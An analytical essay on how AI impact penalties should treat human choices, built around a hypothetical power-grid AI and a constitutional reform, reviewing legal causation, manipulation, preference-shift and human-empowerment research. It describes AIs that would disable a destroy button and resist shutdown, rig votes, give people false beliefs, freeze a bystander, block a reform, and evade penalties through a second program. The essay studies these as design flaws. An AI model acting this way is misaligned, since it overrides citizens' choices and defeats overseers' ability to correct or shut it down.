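Lawyers have long argued about when one person's choice ends another's responsibility. H. L. A. Hart and Honoré defended the view that responsibility for a harm stops at a later deliberate act intended to bring it about, or at a sufficiently abnormal event. Honoré's entry gives the example of someone who wrongly blocks a footpath and forces a walker to take a more dangerous route beside a canal. The person who blocked the path is responsible if the walker falls in, but if a passer-by throws the walker in, we would naturally blame the passer-by, even though the walker wouldn't have been there if the path had been open.

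Honoré bases this limit on people's sense of who they are. Without it, a student's success in an exam would belong equally to the parents, teachers, doctor and partner who made it possible. The Shapley value divides credit for achievements in much the same way. A country that has just written its own constitution could reasonably object to a rule that gives half the credit to the system that runs its power grid.

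In Kennedy, a 2007 English criminal case, the House of Lords applied a short version of this test, ruling that a later act breaks the chain of causation only if it is *free, deliberate and informed*. A drug supplier therefore had not caused the death of a man who chose to take the drug. The Lords recognized exceptions for the young and the vulnerable, and for duress, necessity, deception and mistake. Honoré similarly says that we would naturally say that someone who coerces or deceives another person caused that person's act, but wouldn't usually say so of someone who only gave advice or encouragement.

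The Court of Appeal's *Benjamin Field and The King* (2026) considered how much a person has to know for a choice to be informed. A retired teacher had died after consuming whisky and a sedative. The prosecution argued that the decision to drink was uninformed because the teacher didn't know that the man providing the whisky intended the drinking to be fatal. The court disagreed and quashed the man's murder conviction. In December 2026, according to LBC's *Church warden jailed over murder of retired teacher to face retrial*, five Supreme Court justices also held that the supplier's intention was irrelevant to whether the choice was informed. The teacher knew the drink was whisky, and the supplier's intention didn't change its effects. But there was no direct evidence of whether the teacher took the sedative knowingly. The Court of Appeal found that the trial judge hadn't properly directed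 the jury to decide that question, and a retrial is to follow.

A designer could borrow this test, as the following cases show.

| What the grid AI does | What people then do | Whose choice is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes accurate figures on power cuts | Call a convention | Theirs |
| Threatens a town with a blackout | Vote as the AI demands | The AI answers for it (duress) |
| Publishes false figures | Call a convention | The AI answers for it (deception) |
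| Sends each voter the true fact most likely to change their vote | Change their votes | Theirs on the legal test, but open to dispute |
| Promises cheaper power to districts that back reform | Back reform | Open to dispute |
| Advises a lonely customer who relies on it for company | Votes as advised | Depends on who counts as vulnerable |

The test settles the first three rows without anyone having to work out what the AI intended, which is much harder than checking whether figures are accurate. However, the rule in the Field case would also excuse an AI that had planned the convention from the start, provided it used only true statements and no threats, so it would allow much of what worried Turner.

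The last three rows require a value judgment, and lawyers haven't found a way to avoid one either. Honoré reports the criticism that the test is too vague for controversial cases, so that applying it amounts to deciding who should be liable. *Causation in homicide* (2024) argues that judging how remote or significant a contribution was will inevitably involve policy and morality. Similarly, the Supreme Court of Canada said in an October 2026 negligence ruling that whether the defendant's conduct was a cause in fact is a strictly causal question, but how far liability should then extend is a normative one (quoted in Plaxton, *The dustbin of history?*, 2026).

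English courts have also used a different test where the law had a different purpose. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 2 Interactive key cases* describes a company that kept diesel in a tank with an unlocked tap. An unknown person opened the tap, and the diesel ran into a river. The House of Lords asked whether that person's act was normal or extraordinary, not whether it was free. It found the act normal, so the company was still responsible. Kennedy later confined this approach to the pollution statute involved.

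The grid AI would answer for the convention under the diesel test, because people normally demand reform when they learn that they have been treated unfairly. It would not answer for it under the free-act test. I expect a designer who mainly fears accidents to prefer the diesel test, while one who wants people to stay free to change their society has good reason to prefer the free-act test.

### Manipulation without threats or lies

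An AI can influence people in ways much milder than duress or deception. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found no consensus on what counts as manipulation. It sorts existing definitions by four features: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether it does so covertly, and whether the influence is harmful.

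Incentives are the easiest of the four to formalize. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) uses diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. A decision-maker can have a *control incentive* over something only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that thing, to the decision-maker's reward. In the paper's example, a lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online, which affects attendance and, through attendance, test results. The lecturer can therefore have an incentive to control attendance. Student illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer has no incentive to control it because no arrow leads to it from the decision.

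The grid AI's filter on calls to protest fits this test. If the AI is penalized for people's reactions, what it publishes can affect its penalty by changing public opinion.

An incentive to manipulate doesn't prove manipulation, though. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system may never learn to act on its incentives, and that a language model may pick up manipulative habits from human writing without any incentive. Covertness seems closer to what people object to, since you can't resist or consent to influence you don't notice. But it's hard to measure, because people may misunderstand how a system works, and asking them whether it changed their behavior can nudge them toward saying yes. Measuring harm requires a comparison with how the person would have been otherwise, so the designer must again choose a baseline, this time for what people want.

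### What people would have come to want

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues built such a baseline for software that chooses what to show people online. A recommender rewarded for long-term engagement can increase its reward by changing users' tastes into ones that are easier to satisfy. Comparing users' preferences with their initial ones would catch this, but it would also penalize changes that would have happened anyway, which is the usual fault of a starting-state baseline. Ideally, the researchers would compare users' preferences with those they would develop if they could see and digest all the available content themselves. As a practical substitute, the researchers used the preferences that users would develop if a recommender showed them items at random.

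They tested this on simulated users. One recommender maximized long-term engagement. Another gave equal weight to engagement, to how engaging its choices would be under users' initial preferences, and to how engaging they would be under the "natural" preferences that random recommendations produce. These are the total scores, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs:

| Preferences used to judge the items | Engagement only | With the added terms |
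|---|---|---|
| Those users had at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The users of the first recommender happily consumed things that their earlier selves would have had no interest in. The added terms largely prevented this, but reduced engagement by about 30%. The second recommender was trained on the scores in the lower rows, so its improvement there isn't surprising. More encouragingly, much of the improvement remained when the researchers trained it on a model of users learned from past clicks, which is the kind of data a real company has. But the researchers had set up the simulation so that manipulation would benefit the recommender, and real people's preferences depend on beliefs about the world, which the simulated users didn't have.

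It's hard to say what the equivalent of the random recommender would be for a country debating its constitution. A random selection of news stories would still shape opinion, and nobody has a record of how the citizens' views would have developed without the grid AI.

Even a perfect record might not be enough to decide which human choices the AI must answer for. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines *natural reward evolution* as the way a person's preferences would change if the AI always did nothing. In the paper's main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who rates the experience at −100 before becoming a believer and at 100 afterward. An AI that adds up Bob's ratings as they come in gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps, so it converts him.

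They compared eight objectives for such an AI. One allows the AI to do only things that leave Bob's preferences on their natural course, and in most of their examples this made doing nothing the only optimal policy. Another allows influence if Bob, both before and after the change, would judge the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. Bob's two selves disagree completely, so here too the AI can only do nothing. The other objectives risk allowing influence that people would not want. Every objective was therefore either too restrictive or too permissive, which resembles Turner's trade-off, although the researchers reached it in a different way.

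They also noticed that changing the story can change people's verdict while the mathematics stays the same. If the AI instead gave Bob piano lessons, which he hated at first and then loved, many people would approve, even with the same numbers. A rule based only on the numbers has to treat the two cases alike, so it will get at least one of them wrong. I think this supports Turner's pessimism better than the clinginess post does. A richer model could record that the conspiracy theories are false and that the lessons teach a real skill, but somebody has to decide that those facts matter.

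### An AI with nothing to gain from people's reactions

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, avoid having to say which influence is good. The designer marks some part of the world as *delicate*, meaning that it's hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose. People's political beliefs might be an example. The AI then evaluates each action as if the delicate part would develop the way it would have under some default action. If a is the action, ā the default and Z the delicate part, the AI maximizes

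$$\mathcal{U}(a,\; Z_{\bar a}) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \mathcal{U}(a,\; Z_a)$$

In other words, the calculation removes the path from the AI's action through people's beliefs to its reward.

In their example, an AI tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1 and a short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the AI can push them into a river. An ordinary AI pushes the person in and gets 10. An AI with the path-specific objective calculates as if the person will stay put, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the AI takes the short path, so it still adapts to changes that it had no incentive to cause.

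This approach handles the market hall and the convention better than any value of α. Suppose the designer marks the decisions of the council and the citizens as delicate, and applies the rule to the AI's penalty as well as its task reward. When the AI considers persuading the council, it calculates as if the hall will stay up, so persuasion carries a penalty of 0.1 and gains nothing. When it considers sabotage, it calculates as if there will be no new constitution to be penalized for, so sabotage carries a penalty of 0.05 and gains nothing. Turner's trade-off assumed that the AI still profits from what people do on its behalf. Here the AI is neither rewarded nor penalized for people's choices, so it has no reason to use people or to stop them.

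It also has no reason to be careful with them. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely harm it. They tested the method on simulated users who become more interested in whatever a recommender shows them. It slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. A grid AI with this objective wouldn't stir up anger to get a convention. But if its most convenient way of presenting the figures set one region against another, nothing in its objective would make it choose a different one.

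The method also rules out some useful work. If people ask the AI to reduce demand on winter evenings by explaining to households when power is cheap, the whole benefit comes through the households' decisions. Once the designer marks those decisions as delicate, the AI gets no credit for the explanation. The designer could exempt decisions about when to run the dishwasher and protect decisions about how to vote, but a household's decision about whether to join a boycott of the power company is both a consumer choice and a political one. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what to treat as delicate a complicated ethical decision, and their method leaves it to the designer.

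## Measuring people's options instead of the AI's

An AI that gains nothing from people's choices has no reason to protect their ability to choose. A *human-options measure* gives it a reason by scoring what people can still achieve, whatever happens to the AI's own abilities. If the grid AI gave its forecasts only to the president's party, the measure would count the reformers' loss of options. The designer has to decide whose options count, how to add them up, and what to do when people give up options on purpose.

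### A share in what others can expect

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, rewarded an AI for the state in which it leaves the world for others. The AI works alone until its task ends in some final state s′, and then other agents with fixed habits act in that world. The AI may not know who they are or what they want, so it works from a set of possible value functions V, each with a probability P(V). Its reward for the last step is

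$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$$

where r₁ is its task reward. The *caring coefficients* α₁ and α₂ set the weight on its own reward and on everyone else's. With α₂ at 0, it ignores the others. Krakovna and colleagues' future-task reward has a similar form, but its value functions describe what the AI itself could do later. Here they can describe people with different abilities, so a vase on the other side of the planet counts if its owner can reach it.

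A loss-only version replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The AI then loses reward for leaving people worse off than they were at the start, but earns nothing for leaving them better off. The worst-off version multiplies each agent's expected return by that agent's caring coefficient and counts only the lowest result.

In a small simulated workshop, two agents each had to make a box, and they shared the only key to the factory. The caring agent's behavior depended on its weight for the other agent:

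| Weight on the second agent | Caring agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

At the lowest weights, the caring agent took the key with it when it left. Returning the key meant a loss of 1 for the caring agent but spared the other agent a loss of 90, so the caring agent returned it once the weight passed 1/90. When the weight was above 1, it let the other agent use the key first, which only moved the loss from the other agent to itself.

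Caring about one agent could also hurt another. In a different test, three agents were walking to an exit, and one of them lost 20 points whenever somebody crossed its garden. When the acting agent gave the garden's owner a weight of 10, it built a fence, which lost it 50 points and forced the third agent to take a longer route.

Like a starting-state baseline, the loss-only version penalizes the AI for changes a society makes to itself. If voters abolish a ministry, the AI is penalized for what the minister loses, and other people's gains don't offset the penalty. The plain sum isn't neutral either, because it rewards the AI for any reform that raises the average return and so gives it a reason to campaign for that reform.

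Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain where a realistic set of value functions would come from, and that different people's returns may be on very different scales. They also warn that an AI might avoid finishing its task, because its effects on others count toward its reward only at the end. A grid AI may never finish. Their version for agents who act at the same time gives the AI a share of the others' rewards as they arrive.

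### Counting the goals a person could reach

One way to avoid the problem of scale is to measure options as probabilities. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham proposed an AI whose whole objective is to increase people's power. They revised the metric and derived more of it from axioms in a successor paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). Neither paper subtracts a penalty from a task reward, but a designer could build such a penalty from the same metric.

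In the 2026 version, a goal is any set of states that a person might want the world to be in. The person's capability C for a goal is 1 once the world is in one of those states. Before that, it is the expected capability at the next step times a discount factor, which makes it a discounted probability of success. The AI doesn't guess which goal anyone has. It uses a model of how people would behave if they had each goal, including their mistakes and social norms. A person's power, in bits, is

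$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

where ζ is above 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Someone who can bring about any of eight outcomes for certain has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Squaring the capabilities favors reliability. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, is worth log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

This preference for reliability has an awkward result in elections. Suppose citizens choose between the old constitution and the new one by majority vote, each expects the others to be equally likely to vote either way, and there is no discounting. With ζ at 2, each citizen's power over the result is:

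| Situation | Chance of getting the result one votes for | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Three voters | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Five voters | 0.69 | −0.08 |
| Millions of voters | about 0.5 | about −1 |
| The AI fixes the result beforehand | 1 for one result, 0 for the other | 0 |

With five or more voters, the AI would *raise* every citizen's measured power by rigging the vote, if we ignore how the constitution affects their options later. A single vote rarely decides the outcome, and the other votes look random to each citizen, so rigging takes away little control while making the result predictable.

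Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that a designer could measure what groups can achieve together. Voters acting together can guarantee either result, which counts as 1 bit, and rigging the vote removes that bit. They present this measure as an alternative, but it seems necessary for a society that changes itself by voting.

### Adding up power across people

The 2026 paper combines individual power into a total with

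$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

A higher ξ puts more weight on people with little power. Suppose ξ is 1 and two people have 1 bit each, so the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If the AI takes away one person's last choice between two options, that person's term rises from 0.5 to 1, and no gain for the other person can make the total better than it was.

The protection is weaker when many other people can gain. With ξ still at 1, taking one person's last choice improves the total if two others go from 1 bit to slightly more than 2. If k others start with 1 bit each, ξ has to be at least log₂(k + 1) to rule out such a trade no matter how much they gain. In a country of 50 million people, that is about 26.

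Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one always raises the total. An AI with this objective would tend to favor a constitution that moves powers from the president to the regions, and to oppose one that does the reverse, even if voters chose it. This bias gives the AI a political position of its own, even if it is one many readers will like.

### What an AI that maximizes human power would do

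In the 2025 paper's one small experiment, a simulated human wanted to reach a square behind a locked door, but the AI didn't know which square. In all five training runs, the AI fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The other predictions in the two papers come from simple mathematical models or informal argument.

Some of the predicted behavior is what a designer would want. The AI would publicly commit to how it will respond to orders, so that people can plan better. It would offer a manageable number of options, usually share resources equally, and ask for confirmation. In a model from the 2026 paper, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and has a discount factor of 0.99. By that paper's formula, obeying at once gives the person a capability of about 0.89 for either goal. Asking for confirmation once raises it to 0.964, but asking twice gives 0.958 because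 of the extra delay, so the AI asks once. The 2025 paper predicted that it would ask twice with the same error rate and discount factor.

A more worrying prediction is that the AI might give people false beliefs about one another if true beliefs would lead them to a bad outcome. For example, people often join a protest only if they expect their neighbors to come, so an AI trying to avoid a violent stalemate could let each of them think the others were staying home.

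The AI would also usually disable a button that destroys it, because people who rely on its help would permanently lose power. It would leave a pause button working in most cases. But in a simulation where people had 100 bits with the AI's help and 90 without it, the AI left the pause button working only if the chance of someone pausing it at each step was below about 1 in 11. If the convention votes to scrap the grid AI, an AI with this objective has a reason to resist, and that reason is stronger the more the country depends on it.

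Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI plan as if it might break down at any step, which should discourage it from making people dependent on it. They are less sure that resisting shutdown is a fault, since the AI would resist only when people keep more power that way, as measured by the metric. That defense depends on the metric being a good one, and an AI following it would also rig elections, at least when the metric is applied to individuals.

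### How helping one person can trap another

An AI can also reduce some people's options by increasing someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using three agents on a five-by-five grid: a user, an assistant that helps the user, and a bystander. The user and the bystander each walked toward goal squares, and movable boxes could block their way.

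The researchers measured the bystander's *effective empowerment*, which is how much information the bystander's actions carry about where the bystander will be three steps later. The measure is high if each move leads to a different square and zero if the bystander can't move. They defined an assistant as *disempowering* the bystander if the total over an episode is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random.

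They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. They trained some assistants to maximize the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. Neither objective took the bystander's options into account. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
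|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differed significantly only in the last two rows, where the assistant was most capable. When the goal-inferring assistant could freeze the bystander, it did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. The researchers attribute this to the assistant treating the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. When the other assistant calculated the user's empowerment, it already assumed the bystander would move randomly, so it had less reason to stop them.

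In one push-only layout, the assistant pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. No one had given it a reason to harm the bystander. A grid AI that works for the government could treat the opposition the same way, just by keeping as many options open for ministers as possible.

The percentages depend on the comparison with a random assistant, though. In another layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner and the assistant left them there. This inaction counted as disempowerment because a random assistant sometimes moves the box by accident. With an inaction baseline, it would not have counted as a loss. The layout generator also placed boxes around the user at the start to give the assistant something to do. The study is good evidence that an assistant can cause this kind of harm without intending to, but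 its percentages are a weak guide to how often that would happen outside the grid.

Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximized the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it in 110 other layouts. In 106 of these, an assistant serving only the user disempowered the bystander. Compared with that assistant, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. The researchers chose to weight the two people equally, and they point out that there is no correct answer about whom to favor.

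### Preserving options without maximizing them

An AI that maximizes people's options has a reason to reorganize their lives, because almost any arrangement could be changed to give somebody more choices. In the locked-door example, it would fetch the key without being asked. An AI that only has to preserve options can leave people alone, as long as it doesn't lock doors they could otherwise open.

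Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper has "preserving" in its title, but they mostly study maximizing human power, softened so that the AI doesn't always choose the highest-scoring action. They also describe an AI that helps its user in the ordinary way, but only through actions that keep expected long-term human power at or above a floor, which is the value it would have if today's level lasted forever. They warn that some rules of this kind may be impossible to satisfy. If a drought or a war is reducing everyone's options, for example, the AI may have no action that keeps the total above the floor.

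Turner's idea of *non-obstruction* is a stricter form of preservation. Take a set of goals that people might have, and let V_P be how well they would actually do at goal P, given how they would behave. The AI is non-obstructive for that set if, for every goal P in it,

$$V_P(\text{AI on}) \;\geq\; V_P(\text{AI off})$$

Because the condition applies to each goal separately, the AI can't make up for blocking one goal by helping with another. The condition also covers some kinds of manipulation. If a shopper who asks the AI for advice would end up buying blue shoes whatever color they wanted, the AI has obstructed the goal of buying red ones.

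Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, treat non-obstruction as a formal version of human control and compare it with conditions for safe shutdown. One of these conditions, *caution*, requires that shutting the AI down never leaves people below a neutral level of expected welfare. Without it, an AI could obey every shutdown order and still avoid being shut down by making itself indispensable. Caution is the condition that an AI would probably fail if it disabled its own destroy button.

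Non-obstruction handles human reactions surprisingly well. When the grid AI's figures lead people to adopt a new constitution, the change counts as a deviation from an inaction baseline. Non-obstruction depends instead on what would have happened if people had wanted to keep the old constitution. They would have read the figures and kept it, so the AI hasn't obstructed them.

This reasoning treats the people as a single agent with a single goal, as Turner did when he set up the problem. If most people in a country turn against the old constitution, a citizen who prefers it does worse with the AI on. If the designer applies the test to each citizen separately, the AI fails whenever the figures help one side of a dispute. As with the rigged vote, the result depends on whether the designer measures what each person can do alone or what people can do together.

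### Revolutions and choices that remove choices

A revolution usually takes options away from rulers, gives some to others, and makes life harder for nearly everyone while it lasts. A loss-only measure counts the rulers' losses and the hardship but not the gains. Heitzig and Potham's objective can count all three, but whether the revolution scores well depends heavily on how much the AI discounts the future.

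Suppose everyone has 2 bits of power, and a revolution would reduce this to 0 for one year and then raise it to 3 permanently. With the objective's exponents set to 1, each year adds 2 to the power of −I per person, where I is that person's power in bits, to a total that the AI tries to keep low. That is 0.25 under the old regime, 1 in the year of the revolution and 0.125 in each later year. Compared with the old regime, the revolution adds 0.75 to the total in its first year and subtracts 0.125 in each later year. If the AI's yearly discount factor is 0.9, the later reductions sum to 1.125 after discounting, so it favors the revolution. At 0.8, they sum to 0.5, so it opposes the revolution. Whether the people want a revolution affects the calculation only through the AI's predictions of what they will do.

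People also give up options deliberately. A gambler may ask a casino to refuse them entry, and a constitutional convention may adopt a bill of rights that no later majority can repeal. Before the convention votes, the country can have either a permanent bill of rights or one that a majority can change, but afterward it can have only the permanent one. The people's options, measured as a group, have fallen from 1 bit to 0, and a penalty on lost human options counts this loss against the AI unless the design excludes it.

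An inaction baseline does this only if the convention would have adopted the clause without the AI. If people adopted it because of the AI's figures, or asked the AI to draft it and couldn't have managed without its help, the AI still has a reason to prevent the choice. Measuring people's options therefore doesn't solve the problem of human reactions.

Heitzig and Potham offer a partial answer in their 2025 analysis of irreversible orders. Their AI has a reason to delay such an order, since people can change their minds in the meantime. But it eventually obeys, because if it never did, people wouldn't have had the option at all. They predict that a more patient AI will ask for confirmation more times. A second vote on a permanent clause seems reasonable, and some constitutions require one, but an AI that plans centuries ahead might keep asking for a very long time.

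Non-obstruction gives a clearer answer because it measures people's abilities before they choose. The set of goals can include "Make the bill of rights permanent." An AI that blocks the clause makes people less able to achieve that goal, so it fails the test. An AI that lets the clause pass doesn't fail merely because people have fewer options afterward, since those who wanted to keep their options open could have voted against it. A penalty based only on the options left after the vote can't make this distinction.

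There is still a case for counting some of the loss, because the convention binds people who aren't born yet, while the gambler binds only himself. But a permanent clause may also protect those people, if it stops a later majority from closing newspapers or canceling elections. Someone has to weigh the options the clause takes from future citizens against those it secures for them, and a penalty on lost options would give part of that decision to the AI.

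## Working one social reform through every combination

Whether an AI gains by stopping a reform depends on the combination of baseline, deviation measure and penalty weight, so this section works a single reform through the combinations. The example is invented and nobody has run it as an experiment, but its figures follow from the published formulas.

A country has either its old constitution (Old) or a new one (New). The new one forbids any return to the old, so New is permanent. The AI that runs the power grid can block the reform, say by cutting power to the convention hall, and each block lasts one step unless the AI renews it. The discount factor is 0.9.

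*State distance* is 0 if two situations have the same constitution and 1 if they don't. Naiff and Goel describe each situation as a list of features and take the largest difference between the lists, so a reform that changed fifty features by 1 each would still score 1. Relative reachability is measured over the two constitutions. AUP averages the differences for two auxiliary goals, one that gives a reward of 1 per step under the old constitution and one that gives 1 per step under the new.

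### What each constitution is worth to the AI

| What the AI could do | From Old | From New |
|---|---|---|
| Reach Old (undiscounted) | 1 | 0 |
| Reach New (undiscounted) | 1 | 1 |
| Collect reward for the old order | 10 | 0 |
| Collect reward for the new order | 9 | 10 |

A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. From Old, the AI has to wait one step for the new order, so that goal is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The absolute AUP difference between the two situations is therefore

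$$\frac{|10 - 0| + |9 - 10|}{2} = 5.5$$

Most of this figure comes from the AI's power over people. The old order is worth 10 to the AI only because the AI could block the reform forever. If the AI couldn't block it, the people would reform after one more step. The two values from Old would then be 1 and 9, and the difference between Old and New would be only 1. An own-power measure therefore treats losing the power to suppress people like losing any other power.

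### Case A: the reform was coming anyway

In Case A, the people will adopt the new constitution at the next step unless the AI blocks them. The table compares situations one step after the AI's choice, without rollouts. The inaction and stepwise baselines are the same here because the AI has made only one choice.

| Measure | Starting state: let it happen | Starting state: block | Inaction: let it happen | Inaction: block |
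|---|---|---|---|---|
| State distance | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reachability, decrease-only | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reachability, absolute | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| AUP, decrease-only | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| AUP, absolute | 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Human options in bits, decrease-only, one-step block | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human options in bits, decrease-only, permanent block | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Outside the human-options rows, each baseline works the same way for the reform as it did for the sushi, whichever measure is used. The measures differ only in the penalty they give for blocking the reform under the inaction baseline, and that penalty varies widely.

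Decrease-only reachability neither rewards nor deters blocking. An AI that blocks stays in Old, from which it can reach both constitutions, while in the inaction baseline it could reach only New. Because blocking loses no reachability, the AI receives no penalty. The sushi test was a poor way to find this weakness, because the AI earned no more by taking the dish than by leaving it. A grid AI that prefers smooth demand to a noisy campaign would have a reason to block, and this penalty would not stop it.

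The penalty for blocking is zero only if reachability is undiscounted. In Krakovna and colleagues' discounted version, with a discount factor of 0.9, New's reachability from Old is 0.9 instead of 1 because it is one step away. The penalty for blocking is then 0.1 / 2 = 0.05. This penalizes delay, so it would be the same if the AI had blocked a vote on the color of the flag.

The absolute AUP penalty for blocking looks much stronger, but 5 of its 5.5 points come from the AI's *gain* in ability to keep the old order. Naiff and Goel report that Stuart Armstrong's loophole of a second AI gets around penalties on gains but not penalties on losses. Suppose the grid AI writes a separate program that keeps the old order in place, but lets the reform through as soon as the AI itself starts pursuing either auxiliary goal. From Old, the AI could now collect only 1 for the old order and 9 for the new.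 The values from New are 0 and 10, so the penalty falls from 5.5 to 1 per step, even though the old constitution is still in place.

Turner and colleagues' own formula gives less than 5.5 because it adds the differences and divides by SCALE. If each Q-value includes the reward for the current step, the Q-values for the two goals are 10 and 8.1 for blocking, and 1 and 9 for doing nothing. PENALTY is then 9 + 0.9 = 9.9 and SCALE is 10, so the scaled penalty for blocking is 0.99λ, or about 0.66 per step with their default λ of 0.67.

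### Counting what the people can reach

People can reach two constitutions before the reform and one after it, so by Heitzig and Potham's measure their power falls from log₂ 2 = 1 bit to log₂ 1 = 0. Measured against the starting state, the reform therefore gets a penalty of one bit. Blocking the reform for one step gets no penalty, because the people can still choose afterward. Blocking it permanently gets the same penalty as the reform, since it also leaves them with one constitution.

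The inaction columns are more troubling. In the baseline, the people have already reformed and have 0 bits. A permanent block also leaves them with 0 bits, so the measured loss is zero, even though they chose their constitution only in the baseline. An absolute penalty is no better, since it gives a permanent block 0 and a one-step block 1. The temporary block gets the higher penalty because it leaves people with more options than the baseline does.

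As with the permanent bill of rights, the problem comes from counting options after the choice. Heitzig and Potham calculate a person's chance of reaching each goal under the policy the AI will follow, so a designer can take the measurement before the vote. If the AI will step aside, the people can get either constitution and have 1 bit, but if it will block any reform, they have 0. Blocking therefore takes 1 bit from them and stepping aside takes nothing, which is the result most people would want.

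Case A also shows the size of the starting-state fault in the loss-only rule from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues. Suppose the rule gives equal weight to one supporter of each constitution. If the AI finishes its task in Old, the people reform one step later, so the old order's supporter can expect 1 and the new order's supporter 9. If it finishes in New, they can expect 0 and 10. With the starting state as the baseline, the penalty is 0.5 for letting the reform happen and zero for blocking it.

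### Case B: the reform follows from the AI's answer

In Case B, nobody is planning a reform. A citizen asks the AI which districts lose power most often, and the AI can answer or stay silent. If it answers, the people become *informed*. They still have the old constitution, but they will replace it at the next step unless the AI holds them back.

| Auxiliary goal | Uninformed | Informed | New |
|---|---|---|---|
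| Old order | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| New order | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

The new order is two steps away from the uninformed state, so its discounted value from there is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. Under the inaction baseline, the people stay uninformed forever, so the absolute AUP penalty after the reform is (10 + 1.9) / 2 = 5.95 per step. The penalty while the AI holds informed people back is (0 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.45 per step.

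Under the stepwise baseline without rollouts, the AI's penalty for answering is 0.45. With rollouts, Krakovna and colleagues take a weighted average over the predicted future, which here puts a weight of 0.1 on the informed state and 0.9 on everything after it. The value of the old-order goal falls from 10 to 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, and the value of the new-order goal rises from 8.1 to 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.9. The penalty for answering is the average of these two changes, (9 + 1.8) / 2 = 5.4.

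| Absolute AUP penalty | Inaction baseline | Stepwise, no rollouts | Stepwise, rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | 0.45 | 0.45 | 5.4 |
| Then letting the reform proceed | 5.95 every step | 0 | 0 |
| Or holding it back | 0.45 every step | 5.5 every step | 0.55 every step |
| Discounted total, answer and let proceed | 54 | 0.45 | 5.4 |
| Discounted total, answer and hold back | 4.5 | 49.95 | 10.35 |

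Under the inaction baseline, which protected the reform in Case A, the AI reduces its total penalty from 54 to 4.5 by answering and then suppressing the result. Under both stepwise versions, suppressing the result carries a higher total penalty than not suppressing it.

The totals of 54 and 5.4 are for the same predicted reform. The inaction penalty is ten times larger because it adds up step by step, while the rollout formula averages over future steps. A designer who switches from the inaction baseline to the rollout baseline but keeps the old weight therefore unintentionally makes the penalty for this reform ten times weaker.

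Rollouts also reduce the penalty for blocking a reform already under way, from 5.5 per step to 0.55. In a rollout, the AI does nothing after its current action, so each block looks like a delay of one step, even if the AI plans to renew it forever. Lindner and colleagues criticize this assumption for a different reason. An AI that jumps may not land properly in the rollout, because it can't act again. They suggest rollouts that follow the AI's actual policy. In Case B, such a rollout would include the continued blocking, and the penalty would again be 5.5 per step.

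Decrease-only penalties do worse in Case B than in Case A. Under the inaction baseline, decrease-only AUP gives the AI a penalty of 5 per step after the reform and no penalty while it holds people back. Undiscounted reachability, now averaged over three states, also penalizes the spread of knowledge. Informed people can't become uninformed again, so the penalty is 1/3 per step for answering alone and 2/3 for the reform. This measure gave the AI no incentive for or against blocking in Case A, but in Case B it gives the AI an incentive to block.

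### Which weights make the AI block

In Case A, suppose first that the AI loses 1 unit of task reward per step by blocking the reform, because it has to neglect its work. With the starting-state baseline, it will still block the reform if the weight β is high enough. Now suppose instead that it gains 1 unit per step by blocking, because demand stays smooth. With the inaction baseline, it will block the reform unless β is high enough.

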